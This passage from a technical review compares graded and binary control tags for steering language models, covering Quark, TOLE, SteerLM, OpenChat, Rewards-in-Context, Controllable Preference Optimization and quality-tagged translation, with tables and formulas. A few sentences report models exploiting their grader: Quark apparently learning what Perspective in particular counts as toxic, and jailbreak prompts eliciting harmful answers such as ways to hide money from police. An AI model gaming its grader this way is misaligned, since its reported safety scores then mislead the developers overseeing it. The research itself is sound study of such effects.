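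The researchers then gave each model the start of a text without a tag and checked whether its completion obeyed the rules:

| Choices in the training tag | Possible tags | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a five-token prompt, one binary tag did almost no damage, while eight or more tags did severe damage. The difference mostly disappeared with longer prompts.

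Without a tag, a model has to guess the kind of text from the prompt and continue it accordingly. Higuchi and colleagues argue that training with tags helps a model continue text of a known kind but gives it less practice at guessing the kind. In support of this, a classifier trained on the models' activations did no better than chance at identifying the tag after five tokens when the models had been trained with three or five possible tags.

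A developer who watched only the training loss would miss the problem, because without tags, average prediction loss was practically the same for all four models, even at the fifth token. Leaving half the training texts untagged did not help, though that is a much larger share than most developers leave.

These 32 tags combine separate yes-or-no facts, so they have no order, and all of them are correct. The experiment therefore can't show how a model handles neighbouring harm levels or tags from a poor grader. Its results are a warning about leaving the tag out. The models predicted text much better when Higuchi and colleagues supplied the tag than when they didn't, and a developer who always puts the safest tag first also supplies one.

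The same effect appears with real text, but it is weaker. On questions without worked examples, the model with three quality levels averaged 45.8, compared with 46.7 for the untagged model. With five worked examples before each question, which make the prompt much longer, the model with three quality levels averaged 46.6 and the untagged model 46.7.

### Faster learning is not finer control

A tag can speed up learning without giving the user any control, so the 26 quality values aren't good evidence for graded harm tags. During training, a score of 47 may signal that a textbook follows, which makes the text easier to learn from. The model benefits from that hint even if it can't write text that would score 47. Every test used an empty tag, so the comparison between 3 and 26 values can't show whether the model can write such text.

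Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that coarse topic and format tags didn't speed up training but did steer the models' writing effectively. If they had judged the tags by benchmark scores alone, they would have missed this benefit.

FineWeb-Edu contains only text that passed a quality cut-off, so its 26 values distinguish among good documents. The equivalent for harm would be finer tags for text that is already harmless, which might help a model learn about style or subject without making its output any safer.

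Models may rely less on a numeric tag when it has many values, which could explain both the MEDA-R and the quality-score results. Requests would then have little effect, as with MEDA-R, and leaving the tag out would do little damage, as with the 26 quality values. This is speculative, and the artificial grammars show the reverse, with finer tags creating more dependence. But in the grammars, each extra choice in the tag made the text much more predictable, which a second decimal of toxicity probably doesn't do. Testing the model trained with fine quality scores on an empty tag, "26" and "50" would show how much it relies on the number.

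### Runs since then

No language-model run from 2026 appears to vary only the number of harm levels. Teams have mostly added other kinds of information. The pretraining tags of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, label each text's content type, language, domain and source. Castillo and colleagues give their model 844 features that can each be active, inactive or left out. This allows control over many more properties, but none of them is graded.

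*Introspective X Training* comes closest to this comparison, using five quality labels in models with 7.5 billion parameters or more. It doesn't vary the number of labels, but it does replace them with written critiques of one or two sentences, which raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.7. Critiques allow much finer distinctions than five labels, but they also describe what is good or bad about a document, so the gain may come from that content rather than from finer grading.

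The same project also improved the grading while keeping the five labels. Scores can bunch together when documents are similar, so for a small fine-tuning dataset, the researchers had a language model compare documents in pairs and used the results to rank them before assigning labels. Average performance rose slightly, from 45.4 to 46.1, which suggests that a developer with compressed or noisy scores could try better grading before adding levels.

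*MIRO* (2025) describes an image generator that trains from the start on several reward scores, by default sorted into equally populated buckets. A refined version redrew the divisions among the top eight of 64 buckets to make them finer, which let a user make a stricter request. The stricter request raised the images' aesthetic score from 6.23 to 6.40, but the images followed their prompts less well, which the aesthetic score doesn't measure. Their score fell from 57 to 54 on GenEval, a test of whether an image shows what the prompt describes.

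Computing time doesn't fully explain why the direct test for harm is missing. Prabhumoye and colleagues report 54 GPU hours for a model the size of MEDA-R. This must mean 54 hours on all 64 of their GPUs, or about 3,500 GPU hours in total, because a single GPU couldn't do the required arithmetic in 54 hours. Two such runs could compare a binary tag with six harm levels, as long as both runs used the same safest bucket and tagged the same share of documents, and both models were prompted with tags that were common in training.

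## Fine-tuning on reward quantiles

Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one, so researchers can more easily compare different numbers of levels. Lu and colleagues did this with Quark, which makes a model less toxic by training it on its own output, sorted by toxicity into quantile buckets. Toxicity fell as they added buckets, but each increase also made the safest bucket stricter, and that may have caused the drop rather than the extra levels.

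### How Quark works

Quark needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a reward, which for toxicity is a Perspective score turned around so that 1 means non-toxic. It then works in a loop:

1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt.
2. Perspective scores the continuations, and they join a growing pool.
3. Quark sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
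4. The model trains on all the groups, with the matching reward token in front of each prompt.
5. The model writes new continuations with the best token in front, and the loop returns to step 2.

A reward token is a control tag that marks which reward quantile a text falls in. Quark sorts its pool of text again in every round, so a mildly rude sentence might start in the fourth of five quantiles and drop to the second as cleaner text is added.

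In step 4, the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k\sim U(1,K)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its continuation, $\mathcal{D}^k$ the group with token $r_k$, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The first term is ordinary next-token training on tagged text. The second is a KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. The penalty applies under every token, so it also limits how much the model's outputs can differ between reward levels.

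Lu and colleagues used Quark to train GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, with five quantiles and 85,000 prompts. On 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035, compared with 0.044 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Perplexity, which here measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5, so the text stayed about as fluent. Human raters saw no overall difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO, judging each less toxic in 12% of the comparisons.

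### Three to nine quantiles

Lu and colleagues repeated the training with 3, 5, 7 and 9 quantiles. More quantiles lowered toxicity and slightly raised perplexity. They plot the results without listing the values, but the plot's axis for toxicity probability ends at 0.17, so most of the drop from about 0.52 must already have occurred with three quantiles. With five, toxicity probability was 0.035 on the validation prompts, so going from five to nine could lower it by at most 3.5 percentage points.

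Lu and colleagues searched values of $K$ from 2 to 10 but report no result for 2, so their results don't compare graded tags with binary ones. They also didn't run enough repeats to estimate random variation. For a different task, reducing repetition, they chose eight quantiles.

The proposed explanation for the trend is that a finer division raises the average reward in the best quantile. This is a reason to make the top level stricter, which could also be done with two tokens. Going from three quantiles to nine shrinks the best group from 33% of the pool to 11%. By the $\log_2(1/p)$ formula, this doubles the best token's shift from 1.6 to 3.2 bits.

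Quark's loop then magnifies the difference. Suppose that the model learns every quantile perfectly, that there is no KL penalty, and that each round adds as many texts as the pool held at the start. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the share of the original model's output that the best token covers after $r$ rounds of new samples:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{K+r}{r+1}}$$

| Quantiles | First sort | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 16 rounds |
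|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 18 |
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 171 |
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 5,985 |
| 9 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 165 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Lu and colleagues used sixteen rounds. A real model gets nowhere near the last column, because it learns imperfectly and the KL penalty holds it back. But the number of quantiles clearly determines both how many levels a user can request and how hard each round pushes the model towards high rewards.

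With more quantiles, each quantile's token also gets fewer training examples. Over 8,000 steps of 128 examples, the token for the best quantile appears about 341,000 times with three quantiles and 114,000 times with nine. Toxicity was still lower with nine, so in this range the benefit of a stricter target outweighed the effect of having fewer examples.

An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the best fifth of the pool as it is and merging the other four groups under a single "bad" token. If the merged version did as well as the five-token one, the extra levels would have contributed nothing to safety. Lu and colleagues say a toxicity run takes about 100 GPU hours, so the experiment would need little compute.

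### Levels that keep their order but change their meaning

At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. This pattern is better evidence for graded control than low toxicity with the best token alone, because it shows that the model had learned the correct ranking of all five levels.

But text generated with every token also became less toxic as training went on. The pool was filling with cleaner text, so the middle group became cleaner too. The tokens therefore don't correspond to fixed levels of harm, so the middle ones can't provide calibrated control.

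Lu and colleagues also suggest that, before releasing a model, a developer could erase the stored vectors of the tokens for the most toxic levels, so that nobody could request them. A developer with five tokens can choose how many levels to remove, while one with two can remove only "bad". Lu and colleagues expect this to make misuse less likely but not to prevent it, since the model's other parameters stay the same.

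### What the lower quantiles contribute

Lu and colleagues tested whether training on the lower quantiles is useful when users only ever request the best one. They also varied how the model produced new samples. All these runs used five quantiles. Diversity is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| New samples come from | Model trains on | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
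|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best token | All quantiles | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Random token | All quantiles | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model | All quantiles | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Best token | Best quantile | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Model without tokens | Best quantile | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

Training on only the best quantile cut toxicity probability from 0.035 to 0.014, but the text became much less fluent and nearly half as varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of high-reward texts. Including the lower quantiles seems to protect against this by giving the model more text to learn from. A single token for everything below the best fifth might be enough, instead of four separate tokens, because it would keep the same text in training.

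The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A token placed before every training example carries no information, so the two models trained on only the best quantile should have been about equally toxic, but one had a toxicity probability of 0.014 and the other 0.146. Lu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that reward tokens help, but the runs may also have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

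### Noise inside the quantiles

In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) also tried 3, 5, 7 and 9 quantiles with a later method. Final performance was similar in all four settings, although training was slightly faster with 5 or 7.

Their method, TOLE, gives each token its own reward. A classifier estimates the probability that the text so far has the wanted property $c$, and the reward depends on how much the new token changes that estimate:

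$$r=\sigma\big(P(c\mid y_{\le i+1})-P(c\mid y_{\le i})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A word that leaves the estimated probability that a sentence is harmless unchanged gets a reward of 0.5. If "clown" lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.4, it gets a reward of 0.38.

TOLE then sorts the rewards, divides their range into $q$ intervals at the quantiles, and adds random noise that keeps each reward inside its interval. In simplified form, a reward between the boundaries $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ becomes

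$$\hat r=b_i+(b_{i+1}-b_i)\,u$$

where $u$ is a noisy number between 0 and 1. Two rewards of 0.51 and 0.54 in the same interval may swap places, but both stay below a reward of 0.60 in the next one.

The noise keeps the model from learning the classifier's exact scoring patterns. When Li and colleagues trained on the unaltered rewards, the model controlled sentiment less accurately and wrote less varied text. When they added noise without the interval boundaries, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise. With the boundaries, the model could still learn from the order of the intervals even when the noise was large. They think training is slower with three quantiles because the order becomes too vague, and with nine because the intervals leave too little room for noise.

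In TOLE, the model isn't told which quantile a reward came from, so a user can't request one as they could with a control tag. Training aims to maximize reward however many quantiles there are. In Quark, adding quantiles makes the best level stricter. Both results make sense if strictness matters a good deal and the number of levels matters little, though neither experiment was designed to test that.

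There is also a simple reason why three quantiles might do as well as nine in TOLE. Even if the noise completely shuffled the rewards within each interval, the correlation between a reward's old and new rank would be

$$1-\frac{1}{q^2}$$

That is 0.89 with three intervals and 0.99 with nine, so three already preserve most of the ranking. It would be 0.75 with two. Like Lu and colleagues, Li and colleagues stopped just short of the binary case, where a difference would be easiest to see.

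### Three levels against five in 2026

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues vary the number of risk levels used in fine-tuning while keeping the strictest one fixed. They train a single model that accepts a risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the model's worst behaviour training tries to improve. At 0.2, training aims to raise the average safety score of the worst 20% of responses to a prompt. A lower level is therefore meant to make the model more cautious.

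For this comparison, they trained versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, on different sets of levels and tested them at levels that none had seen. Higher scores mean safer responses:

| Levels in training | Tested at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 8.49 | 8.69 | 9.06 | 9.15 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 8.56 | 8.75 | 8.99 | 9.01 |

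The first two rows, which cover the same range with three and five levels, never differ by more than 0.05, while the standard deviation across five training runs is between 0.16 and 0.23. Liu and colleagues read the small advantage of five levels as support for their theory, in which the possible error at an untrained level grows with the spacing between trained ones, but the advantage is too small to distinguish from chance. The largest gap in the table, 0.18, appears when the training levels stop at 0.5 and the model is tested at 0.8. Covering the whole range may therefore matter more than dividing it finely, though this gap is also within one standard deviation.

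Liu and colleagues also tested whether intermediate requests change the model's behaviour by varying the requested level and scoring the worst 20% of responses each time. At requests of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.22 the scores were 8.42, 8.55 and 8.48, which are too close to tell apart. At higher requests the score fell steadily, to 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. The model could interpolate between trained levels over much of the range, but extra levels at the cautious end would have added nothing.

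Risk levels describe what the model should aim for, so they don't depend on a grader labeling each text correctly, as harm tags do. The main version feeds the level as a number into a small network that adjusts the model's parameters, so nearby levels start out closely related, unlike separate reward tokens. Liu and colleagues also tried writing the level into the prompt, which is closer to a control tag, and found that this controlled risk less well.

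*RC-GRPO* (2026) uses discrete reward tokens to vary an agent's attempts at a task while training it to call software tools. The agent attempts each task several times, each time with a randomly drawn reward token. Training judges each attempt relative to the others at the same task, so the agent learns little when all of them are equally good. In this setup, more reward levels could make the attempts more varied without making the final request any stricter.

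### What carries over to pretraining

Quark creates new training text in every round, whereas a pretraining corpus is fixed. In the run closest to pretraining, the original GPT-2 wrote all the samples, so the text never improved. That run's toxicity probability was 0.183, compared with about 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.035 for full Quark. Most of the reduction therefore came from tagging text whose quality stayed the same, which a pretraining team can also do.

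Lu and colleagues varied the number of quantiles only with the full loop running. In a fixed corpus, only the "First sort" column of the earlier table applies. Nine quantiles would still make the safest level three times as strict as three quantiles would, but the gap wouldn't grow from round to round, so the benefit of more quantiles would probably be smaller than in Quark.

A model that had learned the best token perfectly would have had a toxicity probability of zero rather than 0.183, because the best fifth of the samples contained no toxic text unless more than 80% of all samples were toxic. A strict safest level is useful partly because it leaves room for such errors. A model prompted for text that scores below 0.05 can miss slightly and still produce harmless text, while one prompted for anything below 0.5 has less margin. This favours a strict safest tag in pretraining too, whether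 the scheme has two tags or ten.

Equal-sized groups carry over less well to pretraining. They give every token many examples, so a user can't request a value the model has rarely seen. Rare values may have been the problem with MEDA-R's two-decimal scores. But in web text, most quantile boundaries fall between harmless texts. The same happens in Quark's pool over time, but this matters little there because Quark only needs the best token to keep improving.

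The poor results from training on only the best quantile may not apply to pretraining. The safest fifth of a web corpus can hold many billions of tokens, so a model is much less likely to overfit to it. That fifth could still lack whole subjects, such as crime reporting or medicine, if the grader tends to give them higher harm scores.

One advantage of a fixed corpus is that the model can't search for text that fools the grader. In Quark, each round adds whatever text the grader rewards, including text it rewards by mistake. Lu and colleagues used Perspective both to train and to test their model. When Li and colleagues ran Quark, they tested with Perspective but trained with their own classifier, and toxicity probability was 0.118, compared with 0.035 in the original. Other differences between the two implementations may have contributed, but the original model probably scored well partly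 because it had learned what Perspective in particular counts as toxic.

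## Fine-tuning on attribute scores

Quark's tokens stayed in the right order, but their meanings shifted during training, so no output was the correct one for the middle token. Attribute scores come from a fixed scale, so if a user asks for level 2 of 4, a grader can check whether the text is a 2. Changing the requested level usually moves a fine-tuned model's output in the right direction, but neighbouring levels often give nearly the same result.

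### How SteerLM learns its scales

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained models on seven attributes at once: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. Their starting point was Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had rated each response. They converted every rating to a whole number from 0 to 9, so each attribute has ten ordinal levels. Training has four steps:

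1. One language model, the attribute model, learns to read a prompt and a response and write out the seven scores.
2. The attribute model scores the Open Assistant responses and those in a second, larger collection that has no such ratings.
3. Another language model learns to write each response, given the prompt and a string of scores such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9".
4. That model answers prompts with quality set to 9. The attribute model scores the answers, and the language model trains on them with the scores they actually received.

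Step 3 is conditional pretraining on a small scale, with the score string as the control tag and the loss computed only on the response. After training, the user sets the scores, which default to 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute.

Cleaner scores helped more than several other changes. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers to 80 questions and expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. A model trained without scores reached 79.7%, and one trained with the human ratings reached 96.2%. Extra training on the best responses raised this to 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with the attribute model's predictions raised it to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predictions even out differences between strict and lenient raters. The number of levels stayed at ten, so this comparison measures the effect of noise in the grades, not granularity.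 It also tests only requests for top quality, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers like SteerLM's.

### Four toxicity settings

To test control over toxicity, Dong and colleagues took the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI model, chosen from those that drew the worst responses. Their 43-billion-parameter model answered at four of the ten toxicity settings, and they scored the answers with Perspective.

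| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity obtained | Rise from the setting above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | – |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

The averages are in the right order, but more than half of the rise comes between 0 and 3. Dong and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied. If scores typically lay about 0.1 from their average, the gap between any two rows would be uncertain by about 0.014. The difference between 0 and 9 would then be real, but 3, 6 and 9 would be impossible to tell apart.

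The range is also very narrow. Perspective scores are probabilities, so a request for maximum toxicity produced text with about a 10% chance of counting as toxic, compared with 6% at the minimum. An average of 0.104 is too low for text meant to be maximally toxic, even though Perspective and the Open Assistant raters use different scales and a request for 9 needn't produce a score of 0.9.

One possible reason is that very toxic responses were rare in the training data. Another is that the requested scores may have conflicted. If quality and helpfulness stayed at their default of 9, the model had to write an excellent, helpful and extremely toxic answer, and it must have seen few of those. A developer could test this by lowering quality and toxicity together.

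The humour scale also behaved like a switch. When asked for a joke at settings of 6 or below, the model replied that it didn't know any, but at 9 it told one. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list at settings from 0 to 3, added a cheeky reminder about brushing teeth at 6, and answered with a chat-up line at 9. These are only two prompts, but on them the ten nominal levels produced just two or three kinds of behaviour.

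*SteerLM* doesn't include a version with fewer levels. A later project, *HelpSteer* (2023), used a 0–4 scale with the same method, but only because its new ratings came in that form. It also changed the training data, so its results don't isolate the effect of halving the number of levels.

### Two labels instead of ten

Binary labels in fine-tuning go back at least to Gehman and colleagues, who continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 web documents. They added a toxic or non-toxic prefix to a random sample of them, then gave the model the non-toxic prefix at generation time. This lowered toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.84 on toxic prompts. Further training on non-toxic documents alone, with no prefix, lowered it to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and 0.59 on toxic prompts.

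Prabhumoye and colleagues cut toxicity probability by more than half by using two tags throughout pretraining. The models and training data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the GPT-2 result was weak because the model trained so little with the prefixes, not because there were only two prefixes.

A binary label did much better in Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, roughly 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. Each conversation carried a label naming its source, and users of the finished model always requested the GPT-4 kind. Training also gave GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight. Wang and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured how often the model's answers beat those of older OpenAI models:

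| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Source labels and weights | 77.3% |
| Source labels only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither | 52.7% |
| Neither, GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |

The label did most of the work, and theory predicts this. The training objective has the solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ \pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the distribution of responses $y$ to prompt $x$ from source $c$, $r_c$ is the reward for that source, and $\beta$ controls how strongly rewards count. Every response from one source has the same reward, so the last factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. For an ideal model that knows the source, the weights would change nothing. The 3.3 points they added must come from imperfect learning, perhaps because the model spent more of its capacity on the GPT-4 conversations.

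Wang and colleagues used two classes because they had no ratings of individual conversations and wanted to avoid paying people to compare responses. They note that the source alone can't provide accurate fine-grained rewards, and they concede in their conclusion that rewards could better reflect the quality of each conversation. The source is a noisy measure of quality, since GPT-4 sometimes answers badly and GPT-3.5 sometimes answers well. The coarse label still helped a great deal, probably in part because it was strict, with about one conversation in twelve in the "good" class.

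### Rewards to one decimal place

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) write numeric rewards into the prompt. Separate reward models score each response for properties such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Yang and colleagues rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, round it to one decimal place and fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the tagged examples. These are raw-score tags, with about 80 possible values per reward between −4 and 4.

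For models trained on a single reward, the reward obtained rose with the reward requested. This positive correlation shows that the models generally order the levels correctly, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated. A model that produced 0.2 when asked for 1 and 0.4 when asked for 2 would also show a positive correlation.

Some of the 80 reward values appear in almost no examples. If rewards follow a bell curve, a set of 160,000 responses, about the size used here, contains roughly 6,400 examples tagged 0.0, 860 tagged 2.0, 70 tagged 3.0 and two tagged 4.0. Two rewards in the prompt allow more than 6,000 combinations, and most of those with extreme values never occur.

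Yang and colleagues nonetheless make requests at that edge. A user states how much each reward matters, and a formula turns these preferences into numbers for the prompt. When two rewards matter equally, the formula sets both to about 4, a combination that probably no training example has. The request then amounts to "as high as possible on both", so calibration has no meaning there. This formula still worked better than a simpler one that gives middling values for both.

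To supply examples nearer the edge of the data, they had the model write 20,000 new responses to ambitious requests, scored them, discarded those that were low on every reward, and trained again. This improved results that were already good after the first round of training. Requests beyond the data can therefore help push a model in a desired direction, especially if the developer can generate and grade new text for a second round, which a pretraining corpus does not allow.

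They also criticise SteerLM for using a small number of discrete values, which they say may limit a model's ability to reach rewards higher than those in its data. They didn't test this by rounding their own rewards more coarsely. Their first round of training took 54 GPU hours, so it would take little compute to test the effect of granularity by retraining with whole numbers, or with only "high" and "low", and keeping everything else the same.

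### Training that penalises a miss

Ordinary fine-tuning on tagged responses doesn't check whether the text a model generates matches the requested level. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a real model falls short of an ideal one, which wouldn't need the check.

They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on responses tagged from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and honesty. Harmlessness had only two levels. In a second stage, the model learned from pairs of responses which one to prefer. For an attribute with rating $p$ and requested level $c$, a response earned

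$$g=-\lambda\,|p-c|$$

with $\lambda=0.5$, while attributes that the user hadn't set simply earned their ratings. If the request is 3, a response rated 3 earns 0 and one rated 5 earns −1, so the model learns to prefer the mediocre answer. GPT-4 then scored the finished models' responses from 1 to 10:

| Level requested | Helpfulness, tags only | Helpfulness, with penalty | Honesty, tags only | Honesty, with penalty |
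|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.80 |

With tags alone, the helpfulness levels were in order but close together, and the three lowest honesty levels were nearly the same. Adding the penalty made both ranges much wider but did not space the levels evenly. More than half of the helpfulness range lies between levels 2 and 3, while levels 4 and 5 differ by only 0.05. Honesty is lower at level 3 than at level 2. Both versions learned from GPT-4's ratings of the same kinds of response, so label noise can't fully explain why the tags-only levels are so close, and the training method also matters.

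Most of the added range is at the low end of the scores. At the top level, the penalty raised helpfulness from 6.63 to 6.92 and honesty from 8.54 to 8.80. On jailbreak prompts, the model with the penalty scored 7.64 for harmlessness when asked to be harmless and 1.56 when asked to be harmful, below the 2.60 of a model fine-tuned without tags. A developer who always requests the safest level gains little from this control and has to stop users from requesting harmful levels.

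Later training can also erase the effect of the requested levels. When Guo and colleagues followed the tagged fine-tuning with ordinary preference training that did not use those levels, the two harmlessness settings scored 7.5 and 7.2, with the "harmful" setting slightly safer. Helpfulness varied by less than 0.4 points across all five levels.

Other teams have added their own ways of enforcing a request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make responses follow the requested attributes. Its revised method samples several responses to a request and trains the model towards

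$$P(y\mid a,x)\ \propto\ P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

where $a$ is the set of requested scores and $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the grader's estimate that response $y$ has them. Responses that the grader thinks match the request become more likely.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use reinforcement learning and penalize the model when its average rewards differ too much from the numbers in the prompt. They report that rewards rise steadily with the requested numbers and that control is better than with Rewards-in-Context. But the numbers are shares that add up to 1, so a user requests a balance between rewards, not a level of harm. Because the penalty applies to averages, a model could also satisfy a request for 0.5 by scoring 0 on half its responses and 1 on the other half.

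Fine-tuning a model to follow attribute scores can reduce its fluency. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its modified version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity, while a version trained on written feedback stayed close. A calibration test should therefore also measure fluency.

### One request moves several attributes

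Changing one number can also change properties that the user didn't mention. Guo and colleagues tested their model with the top level of one attribute at a time:

| Request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

Requesting harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score by three points. Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69 for their model, but that figure averages the best score on each test, so it assumes that someone picks the right request each time. Setting several attributes together can help. In one example, with helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed ways to hide money from the police. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it discouraged the idea and suggested legal ways to protect wealth.

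Part of this interference may be unavoidable, since a fully helpful answer to a harmful question is harmful. The training data may also contribute. If the harmless responses are mostly refusals, the model learns that "harmless" means unhelpful. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), which uses special tokens to switch an 8-billion-parameter model's safety behaviour, addresses this by scoring a risky response 0, a refusal 1 and a response that is both safe and constructive 2. Human reviewers agreed with its automatic grader on 97.5% of 2,540 responses. The three classes are different kinds of response, which probably makes them easier to grade than six degrees of severity.

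Harm tags in pretraining can likewise shift the topic if the grader scores some subjects higher than others. A second tag for topic might separate harm from topic, but more harm levels wouldn't.

### Calibrating the request after training

A developer can calibrate a model's levels. *Persona Dosing* (2026) measures how strongly a trait such as sycophancy appears at different control strengths, then uses those measurements to choose the strength for a requested score. Its controls act on the model's internal activations rather than through tags, and their strength is continuous. For a sycophancy score of 40, the three models tested needed strengths of 0.30, 0.38 and 1.11, so the same strength would have had a different effect in each.

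After calibration, the average error between requested and measured trait scores was 4.7 points for Google's Gemma and 6.1 for Meta's Llama, with scores running as high as 96. Errors of that size would make requests five points apart hard to distinguish but leave requests 20 points apart mostly in order, which suggests that roughly five levels are usable. Some requested scores were unreachable. Across seven traits, Gemma could reach 14 of them and Llama 22, and a few of those came with incoherent text. After further training of the controller, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 in one model fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

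The same procedure would work with tags. A developer could generate text at every level, grade it, and tell users what score each level produces. SteerLM's toxicity setting of 9, for example, would be listed at 0.104. This can correct for uneven spacing between levels, but it can't separate two levels that give the same text or reach a score that no level produces. A binary tag could also be calibrated this way if its guidance weight acts as the continuous control, though nobody in these studies tried that with harm.

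Adding a coarse step can also make a fine scale work better. *Where Paths Split* (2026) lets a user request a position between two styles of moral reasoning, one that follows duties and one that weighs consequences. One of the three models tested, Vicuna, couldn't reliably distinguish requests above the midpoint from those below it. Pushing the model to one side or the other before making the fine adjustment substantially improved both separation and calibration. The equivalent for pretraining would be a two-part tag, such as "safe, level 1", so that all the safe levels share a token. That might have helped MEDA-R, whose ten clean values may have had nothing in common for the model to learn.

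### From fine-tuned tags to pretrained ones

A model has already learned what "toxicity" means and that 3 lies between 0 and 6 before fine-tuning starts. That should make a graded scale easier to learn, yet the middle levels in SteerLM were still weak. But fine-tuning sets are small, and their responses come from assistants and volunteers who seldom write anything severe. A pretraining corpus has far more text at every level, including the worst, though its grader may be less accurate. Some of these differences favor fine-tuning and others favor pretraining, so weak middle levels in SteerLM don't predict weak ones in pretraining.

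Fine-tuning also comes after the model has learned from harmful text without any tags, and tags added only at that stage gave less protection in tests by Maini and colleagues. Castillo and colleagues provide some newer evidence that controls learned from the start are more robust. Their 3-billion-parameter model could be steered more strongly than Pythia, an open model of similar size with ordinary instruction training, and kept its behaviour under attacks that defeated steering methods applied after pretraining. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model of the same size and training recipe. But the controls have their own input channel, so these results can't be attributed to early training alone. None of the controls is graded, so it remains unclear whether starting early would help with levels 2 and 3 of a harm scale.

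## Quality tags in translation and robot control

Translation systems and robots also learn from examples of uneven quality, and some developers tag those examples by quality, then request the best level after training. Translation quality and robot speed are easier to measure than harm, so these fields show how graded tags work when the grading is better.

### Ten levels of translation quality

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, trained a 551-million-parameter model on 296 million pairs of English and German sentences. A separate grader scored each pair for translation quality. They divided the pairs by score into ten groups of equal size and added each pair's group number, from 0 to 9, to its English sentence. In early experiments, groups of unequal size had biased the model towards the most common label.

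To request the best translation, a user adds a 9. The table gives scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, for models trained with and without tags:

| Training data | German, no tags | German, top tag | Japanese, no tags | Japanese, top tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 85.8 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 87.8 |
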